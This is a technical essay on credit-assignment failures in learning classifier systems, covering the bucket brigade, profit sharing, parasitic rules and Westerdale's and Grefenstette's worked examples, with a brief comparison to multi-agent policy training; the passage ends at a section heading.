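# Credit Assignment Failures in Learning Classifier Systems and What They Imply for Multi-Agent AI

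## How a classifier system acts, pays its rules and breeds new ones

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns how to act using a large collection of small if-then rules. Each rule, or "classifier" in the field's older terminology, specifies a kind of situation and an action to take in it. The rules compete to act. The program keeps a score for each rule and updates it using the reward that the whole collection earns. From time to time, it copies high-scoring rules with small changes and removes low-scoring ones. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, and a run often starts from random ones.

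John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist who also invented the genetic algorithm, proposed the classifier system in 1976 and built the first working version with Judith Reitman two years later. According to Bull and Kovacs in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Holland then revised the design into what became the standard system. Other researchers found it hard to get the behaviour he had envisaged, and interest waned until Stewart Wilson published two reworked versions in 1994 and 1995.

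Throughout that history, it has been difficult to tell which actions in a long series deserve credit for its success or failure. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of chess, where the move that lost the game usually came earlier than the one just before checkmate and is hard to find. A classifier system must assign credit among hundreds of rules at once, and the result determines which rules survive.

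### Rules and messages

Information travels through the system as messages, which are fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s. Detectors turn what the system senses into messages and place them on a message list. Rules read the list and post their own messages, and effectors turn some of those into actions.

A rule's condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, the same length as a message. 0 and 1 match only themselves, while #, read "don't care", matches either. So the condition 1#1 matches the messages 101 and 111, and each additional # doubles the number of matching messages. The action is also a string, but there # means "copy this position from the matched message". In Bull and Kovacs's example, the rule "if 1#1 then 0#0" matches the message 101 and posts 000.

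Wilson's artificial animal shows what such strings can express. Wilson described it in 1985 at the field's first conference, whose papers appear in Grefenstette (1985), *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*. The animal moves about a grid of food, trees and empty squares and senses only the eight squares around it. Two bits describe each square: 11 for food, 01 for a tree, 00 for nothing. One of its rules reads

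0# 01 1# 0# 00 00 0# 0# → move east

The pairs run clockwise from north, so the third pair describes the square to the east, and its leading 1 means food. A pair that reads 0# matches any square without food, whether it is empty or holds a tree. The rule's five don't-care symbols let it match 32 different surroundings, and it sends the animal towards food in all of them. If the third pair were ##, the rule would match many more surroundings but would be wrong in many of them.

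The full classifier system has a message list, which Wilson's animal lacked. Holland and Burks set out this design for a patent in *Method of controlling a classifier system*. In each cycle, the program compares every message with every rule's conditions, lets the matching rules compete, posts the winners' messages and erases the old list. A message therefore lasts one cycle. If an action has to prepare for another several steps later, either the changed state of the world or a chain of rules must connect them, with each rule in the chain picking up the message of the one before. Every message also carries a pointer to the rule that produced it, so the program can identify which rule to credit.

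### Bidding and the bucket brigade

The message list has limited room, so matching a message is not enough to let a rule act. Each rule carries a number called its strength, which is its accumulated credit, and each matching rule offers part of that strength as a bid. Holland's 1985 paper, which opens the volume that Grefenstette edited, gives the formula:

bid = c × specificity × strength

Here c is a constant well below 1 (Holland suggests 1/8 or 1/4), and specificity is the number of positions in the condition that are not don't-cares. Bull and Kovacs measure it as a proportion of the condition's length, which is easier to work with. The bid includes specificity on the assumption that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant to the current situation. A narrow rule that handles an exception can then outbid the broad rule that covers the usual case.

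In Holland's account, the highest bidders win. Holland and Burks prefer a weighted lottery, so that weaker rules sometimes get a turn. Either way, the program subtracts the bid from the winner's strength and divides it equally among the rules whose messages the winner used. On the next cycle, the winner may in turn receive strength from rules that use its message. When the environment delivers a payoff, the reward to the system as a whole, the program divides it equally among all the rules active on that cycle, in addition to anything they receive from other rules. Holland named the scheme the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. The economic language is figurative, since the program only moves quantities from one stored number to another.

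In an invented example, a robot's battery charger stands behind a closed door, and messages have four bits. Rule A has the condition 00##, which matches the message that the detectors post when the door is closed, and its own message opens the door. Rule B has the condition 11##, which matches Rule A's message, and its own message sends the robot through the door to the charger, where the system receives a payoff of 50. Both conditions specify two of four positions, so each rule has a specificity of 0.5. With c at 0.2, each rule bids a tenth of its strength, which starts at 100.

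On the first cycle A bids 10, wins and drops to 90. No rule receives the 10, because the message A used came from a detector. On the next cycle B bids 10 and pays it to A, which drops B to 90, and then B receives the payoff and rises to 140. A is back at 100, so it has not yet gained anything from opening the door.

The second time through, A again pays 10 and falls to 90. B now bids a tenth of its 140, so A receives 14 and ends at 104, its first gain. B falls to 126, then rises to 176 with the payoff. A is a stage-setting rule, one that earns no payoff itself but makes a later, rewarded action possible, so it can gain only after B has. Holland estimated that a rule that acts n steps before the payoff must wait for roughly n repetitions of the whole sequence before any of the gain reaches it.

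After enough repetitions, both rules settle at a strength of 500. B stops growing when its bid equals the payoff, and A stops growing when it pays out as much as it receives from B. Grefenstette proves that, in a simplified system where one rule acts at a time and all rules bid the same fraction of their strength, every rule in a chain has the same strength at equilibrium, however far it is from the payoff. Holland wanted this result, and it holds for a chain that always runs the same way and ends in the same reward. Grefenstette notes that real systems seldom reach such an equilibrium, because payoffs vary and one rule may belong to several chains.

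Under this formula, a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its average income, so its strength equals that income divided by c × specificity. If two rules have the same income and one is half as specific as the other, the broader rule ends up with twice the strength, and the two bids are identical. Specificity then gives no advantage in the bidding, as it was meant to, and the broader rule has the higher score when the program chooses which rules to copy. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson reached a related conclusion by experiment, that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays. Wilson also found that the competition by bids did not improve performance. The experiments used a simplified classifier system, and Wilson cautioned that the standard one might behave differently.

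The scheme also fails to weaken rules that never match anything, because those rules never pay. Holland and Burks fix this with a small periodic tax on every rule, and optional further taxes on rules that bid and on rules that win.

### Profit sharing

The older alternative waits until the reward arrives. Grefenstette calls it the profit-sharing plan and adapts it from the system that Holland and Reitman built in 1978. It divides the system's activity into episodes, each ending with a payoff, and keeps a record of the rules that acted. At the end it updates every one of them by the same formula:

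new strength = strength − b × strength + b × payoff

The constant b is the bid ratio, the fraction of its strength that a rule bids. In Grefenstette's example, the payoff is 500, b is 0.1 and a rule has a strength of 100. The rule gives up 10 and receives 50, which raises its strength to 140. The gap between its strength and the payoff shrinks by a tenth, from 400 to 360, and each later episode with the same payoff shrinks the remaining gap by another tenth. Strength becomes a running average of recent payoffs that gives the most weight to the latest.

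B's first gain was also from 100 to 140. The gains match because Grefenstette multiplies the payoff by b, while Holland adds all of it, so a payoff of 500 in Grefenstette's formula has the same effect as 50 in Holland's. The two schemes can therefore be compared using the example of the robot and its door.

| Times the robot has reached the charger | Bucket brigade, rule A | Bucket brigade, rule B | Profit sharing, A and B alike |
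|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 104 | 176 | 176 |
| 3 | 111 | 208 | 208 |
| 10 | 206 | 361 | 361 |
| 20 | 343 | 451 | 451 |

Profit sharing credits the stage-setting rule at once and in full, but it depends on an assumption about where episodes begin and end. In chess the sensible episode is a whole game. If the program also gave points for captures, each capture would end an episode, and a rule that prepared the win before the last capture would get no share in it. Profit sharing also assumes a single line of action in each episode, whereas the bucket brigade needs no memory beyond the previous cycle and suits a system in which many rules act in parallel.

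A rule's strength under profit sharing predicts the payoff at the end of the episodes in which the rule acts, whereas its strength under the bucket brigade predicts what it will receive on the next step, usually from another rule. In the robot's case, the two predictions agree in the long run because A always leads to B and B always leads to the charger.

### Breeding

Payment only ranks existing rules. New ones come from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program periodically picks two parents at random, with chances proportional to strength. If the strengths in a population total 10,000, a rule with a strength of 140 has a 1.4 per cent chance at each draw. The program copies the parents and alters the copies through crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts both copies at the same point and swaps the tails. For example, cutting the rules 000:000 and 111:111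 (condition before the colon, action after it) after the second position produces 001:111 and 110:000. Mutation changes a single symbol, at a rate of perhaps one in a hundred. The altered copies replace two existing rules, and weak rules are the most likely to be replaced.

In another paper from the 1985 conference, David Goldberg tested how much breeding new rules helps. Goldberg's system controlled the flow in a simulated natural gas pipeline and raised an alarm when it detected a leak. He ran it with the genetic algorithm on and off. Both versions beat random choice, and the one that bred new rules earned more. The version without breeding caught a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised the alarm so often. In the version with breeding, false alarms fell over time while the share of leaks caught rose.

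In Holland's design, strength helps determine which rule acts now and also determines which rules leave descendants. An error in assigning strength therefore has lasting effects. The timing of reproduction also matters. If the genetic algorithm runs after the robot's second success, rule B is about 1.7 times as likely as rule A to become a parent, though the robot needs both.

The genetic algorithm's usual purpose makes this worse. Engineers mostly use it to find a single best solution, and it is good at filling a population with variants of the current best one. Bull and Kovacs stress that the aim in a classifier system is a cooperative set of different kinds of rules that solve the task together. If the population held only copies of rule B, however good, the robot would be left standing in front of a closed door.

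### Single rules or whole rule sets

Another line of work avoids the problem by breeding complete lists of rules, each a whole program, instead of individual rules. LS-1, which Stephen Smith built at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980, works this way. It tests each list on a number of tasks, scores the list by its results, and breeds the lists that score well. Crossover mostly exchanges runs of rules. For example, the lists (A, B, C, D, E) and (a, b, c, d, e) can produce (A, B, c, d, e) and (a, b, C, D, E). LS-1 learned to find its way through mazes and to play respectable poker. Researchers call this the Pittsburgh approach and Holland's the Michigan approach.

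A system that breeds whole lists of rules never has to divide credit among the rules on a list, because the program scores each list directly and selection acts on that score. A useless rule on a good list gets copied along with the others, but it takes no strength from them and cannot push them out of the population, since selection keeps or discards the list as a whole. The credit failures of classifier systems occur when the population is made up of single rules. The system then has to turn one reward into separate scores for many rules, and a rule that gets more credit than it deserves is likely to displace one that gets less.

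Breeding lists takes a lot of computing. In Grefenstette's experiments, each list held 64 rules and was scored on 20 tasks, and a run took 2,500 such scores, or 50,000 tasks. The test was a grid of 288 states. The system crossed it in eight moves, steering left, right or straight on, and ended on a square worth between 0 and 1,000. Random steering earned 250 on average. Systems that bred single rules reached 468 with the bucket brigade and 632 with profit sharing. A version of LS-1 that ignored the rules' strengths, and chose at random whenever several rules on its list matched, reached 724.

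Grefenstette did not treat the single-rule scores as conclusive, because they depended on settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. The results of bringing back individual credit may be more informative. The average rose to 791 when the system used profit-sharing strengths to choose among the matching rules on a list. It rose to 943 when the system also used bucket-brigade strengths to place rules from the same chain next to one another, so that crossover would keep them together. A system that breeds whole lists can therefore work without credit for single rules, but it learns better with it.

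### Credit and contribution

A rule's strength is a record of payments and does not measure how much the rule helps the system. The rule's contribution measures this, and is defined as the change in the system's expected payoff if the rule were removed or replaced. The robot's two rules each contribute the whole payoff of 50, since the robot never reaches the charger if either is missing. Contributions need not add up to the payoff, and here they total 100. Credit matches contribution in this case, since at equilibrium A and B each take in 50 every time the chain runs.

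Now suppose the genetic algorithm makes an exact copy of rule A. Both copies match the closed door and post the message, so they split B's bid and each receives 25. If either copy is removed, the robot still reaches the charger, so each copy's contribution has fallen to zero while its credit has only halved. If both are removed, the payoff is lost. A rule's contribution depends on which other rules are present and what would take its place, but its strength reflects neither.

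Measuring each rule's contribution directly means deleting the rule, running the system again and comparing the results. These measurements go out of date as soon as the population changes. Strength takes almost no computation to maintain and was meant to stand in for measured contribution. Holland described it as an estimate of a rule's usefulness in the contexts where the rule is active. If the estimate is too high, the rule is free-riding, meaning that its credit exceeds its contribution. Holland called such a rule a "parasite".

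The same two quantities can differ in a team of trained neural networks. A policy is a learned mapping from an agent's observations to its actions, usually a neural network. Under a shared reward, every policy receives the team's full score. That score measures the whole team, as LS-1's score measures a whole list, but training adjusts each policy separately, so each policy is in the position of a single rule in Holland's system. Unlike those rules, policies have no strength to pass to one another, and training normally changes them through many small numerical adjustments, without copying or deletion. A failure documented in classifier systems is therefore a reason to look for a counterpart among policies, but only experiments with policies can establish that there is one.

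## Rules paid for being active when reward arrives

A rule can collect payments under the bucket brigade without doing anything useful. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, argued that such a rule eventually becomes too weak to compete, because it keeps paying its own bid while the rule that should pay it often fails to act. The argument holds for the case Holland describes, but it does not cover a free-riding rule that acts at the same time as a useful one. In that case, payments are divided equally between the two rules, so the free-riding rule keeps its strength.

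### Why a parasite should go broke

The example of the robot and its charger can illustrate the argument, with two changes. Rule B now has a second condition, which matches only when a detector reports that the door is open. The payoff at the charger rises from 50 to 100. Every rule still bids a tenth of its strength, so B settles at a strength of 1,000 and bids 100.

Suppose a rule P has the same condition as rule A, which opens the door, and posts a message that matches B's first condition but does not open the door. One mutation in a copy of A could produce P. If P acts and A does not, the door stays closed, B's second condition fails, and B neither acts nor pays. P has then paid its bid and received nothing. P loses a tenth of its strength each time this happens, falling from 1,000 to 349 after ten attempts and to 122 after twenty.

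Holland wrote only that the buyer will "often" fail to act, so P may earn something. If a passer-by opens the door after three in ten of P's messages, P takes in 30 per message on average, and its strength settles at 300. It then bids 30 against A's 100. P's strength never reaches zero in this case, but P becomes too weak to compete, which is all Holland's conclusion requires.

The argument depends on P acting without A. Holland noted in parentheses that the two might "manage to become active simultaneously" and called this case more interesting, but left it out of the illustration.

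### When both rules act together

This case is not unusual, because Holland designed the message list to hold several messages at once, and A and P match the same situation. If both win a place on the list, A opens the door, and B receives both messages and acts. A and P then split B's bid and receive 50 each.

A rule that bids a tenth of its strength and receives 50 on each run settles at a strength of 500. Without P, A would settle at 1,000. If P appears with a strength of 100 when A is already at 1,000, the first run takes A down to 950 and P up to 140. After ten runs A is at 674 and P is at 361, and after twenty they are at 561 and 451. At 500, P bids 50 and receives 50 on each run, so it keeps its strength indefinitely, although the robot would reach the charger just as often without it.

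Holland's penalty still applies to any cycle in which P acts without A. If A is active in only half of P's cycles, P receives an average of 25 and its strength settles at 250. The penalty therefore weakens free-riding rules in proportion to how often they act alone, and has no effect on those that always accompany a useful rule.

The genetic algorithm then spreads the error. Half of the breeding that used to go to A now produces variants of P, which cannot open doors. Some of those variants will also post a message that B accepts. With nine rules like P in the population, A and those nine each settle at a strength of 100, so nine-tenths of the credit for opening the door goes to rules that do not open it. A then bids only 10, so an unrelated rule that bids 20 can take its place on the message list.

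Deletion is also a danger, because A and P are equally weak and the program is as likely to replace one as the other. Deleting P only lets A recover, but if the program deletes A, the door stays closed and B never acts again. Holland's argument then applies to P, which loses half its strength within seven attempts, but the population has already lost A, the rule it needed.

The damage can also reach earlier rules. Suppose an earlier rule's message triggers A, and a detector triggers P. The earlier rule then receives only A's 50, and its strength halves too. If its message triggers both A and P, it receives 50 from each and is no worse off.

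The program has no record that distinguishes A from P. It tracks which messages matched B's conditions, and those from both A and P did, but it never compares a run with P to a run without it.

Equal splitting does help limit the number of copies of a rule. If B passed each supplier the full 100, every additional copy of A or P would settle at 1,000, and nothing would limit their number. When the bid is divided, each supplier receives less as more are added. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, notes that sharing reward among rules should in principle let the genetic algorithm keep several useful kinds of rule in the population. But P's presence reduces A's share as much as P's own. Later designs tried auctions instead, in which rules buy and sell the right to act.

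### Splitting the payoff

When the environment's payoff arrives, Holland's 1985 scheme divides it equally among all rules active on that cycle, whatever they did. Unlike P, these rules don't have to post a message that another rule can use.

Suppose a rule Q matches the detector message for an open door and posts a message that no rule and no effector uses. Q is active on the same cycle as B, so each receives half of the payoff and settles at 500. B then bids 50 instead of 100, and A's income falls with it. Adding P and Q in turn gives these settled strengths:

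| Rules in the population | A (opens the door) | P (idle beside A) | B (reaches the charger) | Q (idle beside B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | – |
| A, B and P | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | – |
| A, B and Q | 500 | – | 500 | 500 |
| A, B, P and Q | 250 | 250 | 500 | 500 |

In the last row, Q has twice the strength of A, although the robot needs A for every payoff and never needs Q.

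Q's advantage comes from its timing. If the door were open for five cycles before each reward and Q were active on all of them, Q would pay five bids for one share of the reward, and its strength would stay around 100. The idle rule that gains most is one whose condition matches just before the reward and at few other times.

### Paying a stage-setting rule too much or too little

Equal splitting can also reward a useful rule for the wrong thing. Suppose a classifier system has to predict the next letter of a sequence. For sequences that require memory, it needs a stage-setting rule that records what it has just seen.

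An invented sequence that repeats a, b, a, c shows why. The letter after each "a" depends on the letter before that "a". When the input is "b", a memory rule must post a message to record it. On the next cycle, the input is "a", and a rule that matches both "a" and the message can predict "c".

But the memory rule is also active when the system predicts the "a" that follows "b". A different rule makes that prediction and needs only the current letter to do so. If the prediction is correct and the program splits the reward among all active rules, the memory rule receives half, even though it did not make the prediction. It would receive the same half if its message were useless.

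A stage-setting rule can also earn too little, depending on how the program divides bids. The rule that predicts "c" has two conditions, and a detector message matches one of them. If the program assigns half of the bid to the detector message, no rule collects that half, and the memory rule settles at half the predicting rule's strength. In a chain where every rule uses one detector message and one message from its predecessor, strength halves with each step back from the end, so a rule three steps back has an eighth of the final rule's strength.

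Leaving detector messages out of the division fixes this problem. Holland's 1985 formula already left them out, since it counts only the rules that sent messages. How a program treats detector messages determines whether long chains can survive.

The two faults can also hide each other. Suppose every correct letter pays 100. The memory rule gets 50 from the payoff for predicting "a", and 50, half of the bid, from the rule that predicts "c". Its total is 100, the same as it would receive without either fault, but the rule that predicts "a" still gets only half of what it earned. Correcting only the detector fault raises the memory rule's income to 150, and correcting only the payoff fault lowers it to 50. A programmer who looked only at the memory rule's strength would see nothing wrong, and might well conclude that either correction on its own had made the system worse.

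### Taxes

The periodic tax that Holland and Burks use against rules that never act also takes strength from rules that do, so it can weaken stage-setting rules too.

Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength, acts once every 25 cycles, and loses a thousandth of its strength to tax each cycle. Between uses it loses about 2.5 per cent of its strength, a quarter of what it bids. Each time it acts, it receives a tenth of its successor's strength, which has to cover both the bid and the tax, so its strength settles at about 80 per cent of its successor's. If every rule in the chain is taxed at that rate, the rule five steps back has about a third of the final rule's strength, and the rule ten steps back has about a tenth.

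Lower taxes would bring these strengths closer together but slow the removal of dead rules. At a tax of a thousandth per cycle, an inactive rule takes about 700 cycles to lose half its strength. At a hundredth, it takes only 69, but the tax does the most harm to rarely needed rules, and a stage-setting rule that acts once every 25 cycles settles at about a quarter of its successor's strength.

A tax of this kind doesn't help against P either. A tax can separate two rules only if it is based on something that differs between them, and A and P match the same situations, make the same bids and win on the same cycles, so it takes the same amount from both.

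Wilson's 1994 system, ZCS, ties a rule's income to the action it recommends. It has no message list, and each rule recommends an action directly. According to Bull, the program groups the matching rules by recommendation, chooses one action, shares the income among the rules that recommended it, and taxes the matching rules that recommended something else. P would have to recommend some action, and if it recommended anything other than opening the door, it would be taxed whenever the door opened and would earn nothing. But without internal messages, ZCS's rules can respond only to the current situation, so they could not learn what follows "a" in the sequence a, b, a, c unless some form of memory were added.

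### Paying only the rules that set the output

Another repair for the misdirected payoff keeps the message list but, when reward arrives, rewards only the rules that set the system's output. The memory rule then receives nothing for the prediction of "a", only the payment for its message from the rule that predicts "c". In the robot's case, Q receives nothing and B returns to 1,000.

Holland's accounts differ on this point. Bull observes that the 1985 version shares the external reward among all the rules that posted messages, while the 1986 version does not. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) likewise says the environment's reward goes to the rule that triggers the decision. Two programs could therefore both be called "bucket brigade" and differ in whether Q survives.

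The repair works best when there is one output and the reward clearly depends on it, as in letter prediction. A robot has several effectors, so a rule that switches on a lamp when reward arrives also sets an output, and would still be rewarded unless the programmer specified which outputs count. An exact copy of B would also pass the test.

Rewarding only the rules that set the output can also leave a correct rule unrewarded, as when two rules recommend different answers and the program follows the wrong one. NEWBOOLE, a 1990 system by Bonelli and colleagues, instead rewarded every matching rule that gave the correct answer, whether or not the program had followed it. Bull reports that it learned two standard logic problems considerably faster than its predecessor, BOOLE, and a neural network. NEWBOOLE's method requires a teacher who knows the correct answer, because a reward for the action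 taken doesn't show what reward the rejected rule would have received.

P also survives the repair, because all its income comes from B's bid rather than directly from the payoff. Extending the test to bids, so that B pays only suppliers that had set an output, would cut off P, whose message moves nothing, and keep A, whose message opens the door. But it would also cut off the memory rule, which sets no output either. The memory rule and P look identical in the payment records, because each posts an internal message that a later rule uses. Removing the memory rule would stop the system from predicting "c" reliably, whereas the robot still reaches its charger without P.

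### Bridging rules

Holland's remedy for slow credit relies on rewarding every active rule. Under the bucket brigade, a gain at the end of a ten-step sequence takes about ten repetitions to reach the first rule. Holland proposed shortening this delay with rules that stay active for many cycles and so "bridge" the sequence.

The paper's example is a plan for going home. The steps vary from day to day, depending on where the car is parked and which errands need doing. One general rule, the going-home rule, matches what all these variants have in common and stays active until arrival. A second rule starts the plan by posting the message that activates the going-home rule. On the first trip, the going-home rule is active when the payoff arrives, so it gains strength. On the second trip, it makes a larger bid as soon as it becomes active. That bid goes to the rule that started the plan, which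 therefore gains strength after one repetition, however long the trip.

Holland expected the genetic algorithm to build on this by attaching more detailed rules to the going-home rule, and then still more detailed rules to those, until the system had a hierarchy of plans it could adapt to new circumstances.

Holland doesn't say how much strength the bridging rule loses in bids before reward arrives, and that amount affects whether the rule can survive. If its own message keeps it active, it pays its bids to itself and loses nothing. If detector messages keep it active and it bids a tenth of its strength on each cycle, it loses 65 per cent over ten cycles. A broad rule bids a smaller fraction because its specificity is low. At a fiftieth per cycle, it would lose 18 per cent over the same ten cycles.

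At the moment of payoff, the going-home rule may be doing no more than Q. If the detailed rules can manage without its message, removing it would not change the next trip, so its measured contribution over that trip would be zero. Its value would be in helping the other rules gain strength faster, which shows only over many trips. Splitting the payoff equally supports both Q and the going-home rule because a rule only has to be active to receive a share.

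Would paying only the rules that set the output end bridging? The answer below is inferred from the payment rules, not based on an experiment, and assumes that the going-home rule's own message keeps it active.

If no other rule uses the going-home rule's message, then after the repair the going-home rule receives no payoff and no bids from other rules, while its own bids to the rule that starts the plan drain its strength. Credit then reaches the first step of the plan only after travelling back through every later step.

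If the rule that sets the final output does use the message, bridging still works but takes longer. On the first trip, only the final rule gains. On the second, it bids more, and part of that bid goes to the going-home rule. On the third, the going-home rule passes part of this gain to the rule that started the plan. Credit reaches the first step after two repetitions instead of one, still far fewer than ten. So the repair would keep bridging rules whose messages feed into the final decision and remove those that are merely present.

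Even the surviving arrangement leaves the rules in the middle of a plan weak. Suppose every detailed rule needs one message from the going-home rule and one from the step before. The final rule has a strength of 1,000 and bids 100, half of which goes to the going-home rule and half to the step before. That step therefore settles at a strength of 500, the one before it at 250, and so on. The going-home rule collects half of every bid, almost 100 in total over a long trip, and pays a similar amount to the rule that starts the plan, so that rule ends up strong, as does the final one. But a detailed rule five steps from the end has a strength of only 31. The genetic algorithm would probably delete it, and the plan would fail in the middle.

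Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, also doubted that the bucket brigade could adequately reinforce long sequences, and proposed restructuring the sequences instead. The design aims at a hierarchy of modules that keeps every chain of credit short, even when the whole series of actions is long. For example, a sixteen-step task might become four routines of four steps each, with another chain of four to order the routines. Credit would then pass through at most four rules at any level.

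## Rules paid for reaching a step that usually leads to reward

Short chains get credit to early rules sooner, but they don't make the credit more accurate. Under the bucket brigade, a rule receives the next rule's bid, which reflects how well that next rule has done on average across all the situations in which it acts. Suppose the next rule usually earns a reward but always fails in the one situation that the earlier rule produces. The earlier rule still receives the whole bid, although its path never leads to a reward. This can happen in a chain of three rules, with only one rule acting at a time.

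### Westerdale's three sequences

Thomas Westerdale described this failure in *The Bucket Brigade Is Not Genetic*, a paper in the 1985 conference volume that Grefenstette edited. His example has seven rules, a to g, and the environment allows only three sequences: a-b-c, d-b-e and d-f-g. Only rule e earns a payoff, which is 10.

Westerdale supposes that a-b-c and d-b-e are equally common. Rule b then receives 10 from e half the time and nothing from c the other half, an average of 5. Because b draws on what it has accumulated, it passes back an average of 5 to whichever rule acted before it. Rule a receives that 5 every time it acts, though a-b-c never earns a payoff. Rule d receives it only when b follows, because f has nothing to pass back. So d averages less than 5, even though every payoff the system receives comes from a sequence that starts with d.

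If a-b-c and d-b-e each make up two-fifths of the sequences and d-f-g the remaining fifth, the rules receive these average amounts each time they act:

| Rule | Bucket brigade | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5.0 | 0 |
| b | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| e | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| f | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 |

Profit sharing ranks a and d correctly because it credits each rule with the payoff of the episodes in which that rule acted. Rule a lowers the system's average payoff. Without it, the system would always start with d, and the average would rise from 4 to 6.7.

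### When a reward scheme is safe

Westerdale calls a reward scheme safe if its adjustments never lower the average payoff in expectation, whatever the current state of the rules. A single unlucky update may still lower the average payoff. The bucket brigade isn't safe, and the three sequences show how it can fail.

In Westerdale's version of the scheme, each rule has two numbers instead of one strength. Its cash balance changes as it makes and receives payments, and its availability sets its chance of acting. Each time a rule acts, its availability rises in proportion to its cash. The program then scales down the availabilities of all the rules that could have acted, to keep their total constant. A rule's availability therefore tends to rise relative to its rivals' if it has more cash than they do.

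As a result, rule b gains on f after d, which raises the average payoff, but rule a gains on d at the start, which lowers it. The net effect can be calculated from the update rules if each update is small, the cash balances have settled, both choices adjust at the same rate, and the first rule's payment leaves the system. Starting from the frequencies in the table, the average payoff rises from 4 to about 4.2 and then falls back to 4. By then f has died out, and a acts in 60 per cent of sequences. Both a and d are always followed by b, so they receive the same payments and neither gains on the other. The average therefore stays at 4, although the system could earn 10 every time by always starting with d.

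A worse start leads to a worse result. If the system begins by choosing a 60 per cent of the time, and b only half the time after d, the same calculation gives a steady decline:

| Share of sequences starting with a | Share of d's sequences continuing with b | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 72% | 60% | 1.68 |
| 84% | 70% | 1.12 |
| 96% | 80% | 0.32 |

The payoff keeps moving towards zero. Each adjustment also weakens b, because b acts more and more often in the sequence that fails. But a still receives more than d as long as f sometimes acts.

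Westerdale based a safe scheme on population genetics. In the genetic model, a program tests each long string of rules in a population from the same starting state, adds up its payoff, and gives it offspring in proportion to the total. The program then breaks the strings into single rules and recombines them at random. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection guarantees that the expected change in average payoff is never negative. Westerdale showed that a system with one rule acting at a time can produce the same average changes. The system shares each payoff among all the rules that acted recently, giving less for each step further back, and takes a matching penalty from rules that were eligible to act. The guarantee holds in the limit as the reduction per step approaches zero.

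Westerdale then built a population of strings that behaves like the bucket brigade, which required an extra operation the paper calls "crazy recombination". After testing the strings, the program cuts them up and rejoins the pieces before adding up the payoffs. Each rule must still follow the same kind of rule as before, but the two may come from different tests. The e from a d-b-e string, with its payoff of 10, can therefore end up after the b from an a-b-c string. Rule a then gets credit for a-b-e, a sequence that the environment never allows.

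In Westerdale's terms, the bucket brigade rewards subgoals. Rule b's condition is supposed to describe states from which b leads to a payoff. When rule a reaches a state that meets this condition, the scheme rewards a in full, even if b can't succeed from there, because the fault is in b's condition. *Local Responsibility*, a chapter of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, compares this kind of local policy with a global one. An agent gets credit under the local policy for doing what its supervisor asked, but under the global policy only if the result also serves the original goal. Minsky adds that the global policy leads to slower learning, because agents often learn nothing from their experiences. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to reward a language model for each step of a solution or for its final answer.

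### Ten states and seven rules

Three years later, Grefenstette tested both kinds of credit on a small example with ten states and seven rules. Every episode starts in state A or state B, chosen at random, and lasts three steps. From A, rules R1, R3 and R6 act in turn and earn 1,000. From B, R2 acts first, and then the system chooses between R4 and R5. R4 leads to state F, where R6 acts and earns nothing. If the system chooses R5, R7 acts next and earns 300. Grefenstette compares this to the end of a game of Othello, where a wide win is worth 1,000, a narrow win 300 and a loss nothing.

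R6 is the only rule that acts in two states. It makes the same move in both, which wins in state E but loses in state F. Grefenstette thought rules like this were fairly likely in any large problem where rules match more than one state.

The experiment ran without the genetic algorithm, so the results reflect credit assignment alone. Every rule started with a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of its strength. When two rules matched, their chances of acting were proportional to their bids. Each scheme ran for 1,000 episodes. The last column below gives the calculated average level at which each strength should settle under the bucket brigade.

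| Rule | What follows it | Profit sharing | Bucket brigade | Bucket brigade, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R3 | 1,000 | 648 | 600 |
| R3 | R6, in state E | 1,000 | 645 | 600 |
| R6 | 1,000 from E, 0 from F | 999 | 531 | 600 |
| R2 | R4 or R5 | 299 | 567 | 500 |
| R4 | R6, in state F | 4 | 644 | 600 |
| R5 | R7 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R7 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R6's strength is an average over its wins in E and losses in F. R4 receives R6's bid each time it acts, so its strength follows R6's, even though R4 has always led to a loss. R5's strength follows R7's to 300. R4 then outbids R5 by about two to one, so the system loses about two-thirds of the episodes that start in B. Those losses lower R6's strength to 600, which also lowers the strengths of R3 and R1, although their own path earns 1,000 every time. R2's strength is a mixture of R4's and R5's,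 well above 300, the most an episode starting in B can earn.

The measured strengths scatter around the calculated ones because R6's strength keeps changing. From 600, one loss lowers it to 540 and one win raises it to 640, and the strengths of the rules before it follow with a delay.

Profit sharing corrected the choice within the first few dozen episodes. R4 lost a tenth of its strength each time it acted, while R5's first success raised its strength from 100 to 120. R4's final strength of 4 means that it acted only 30 or 31 times in the whole run. Once R4 had almost stopped acting, R6 rarely acted outside state E, and its strength rose towards 1,000. R6's condition still matched F, but the system no longer went there.

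The system could earn at most 650 per episode on average. Profit sharing earned 628 and the bucket brigade 526. R4's roughly thirty losses lowered the profit-sharing average by only about 9 points per episode, and the rest of the shortfall is small enough to have come from starting in B slightly more often than in A.

If the genetic algorithm had been running, the bucket brigade's error would have affected breeding too. R4's strength of 644 is about 18 per cent of the total, so R4 would have had about an 18 per cent chance of being chosen as a parent at each draw, compared with about one in a thousand under profit sharing. Deletion would also have gone wrong, because R5 and R7, which together earn 300, were the weakest rules in the bucket-brigade system.

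More training wouldn't have helped, because R4's strength was already near the level where the bucket brigade holds it steady. A hierarchy of the kind Wilson proposed keeps chains short, but it wouldn't have changed this chain, which had only three rules.

### Credit moves between paths

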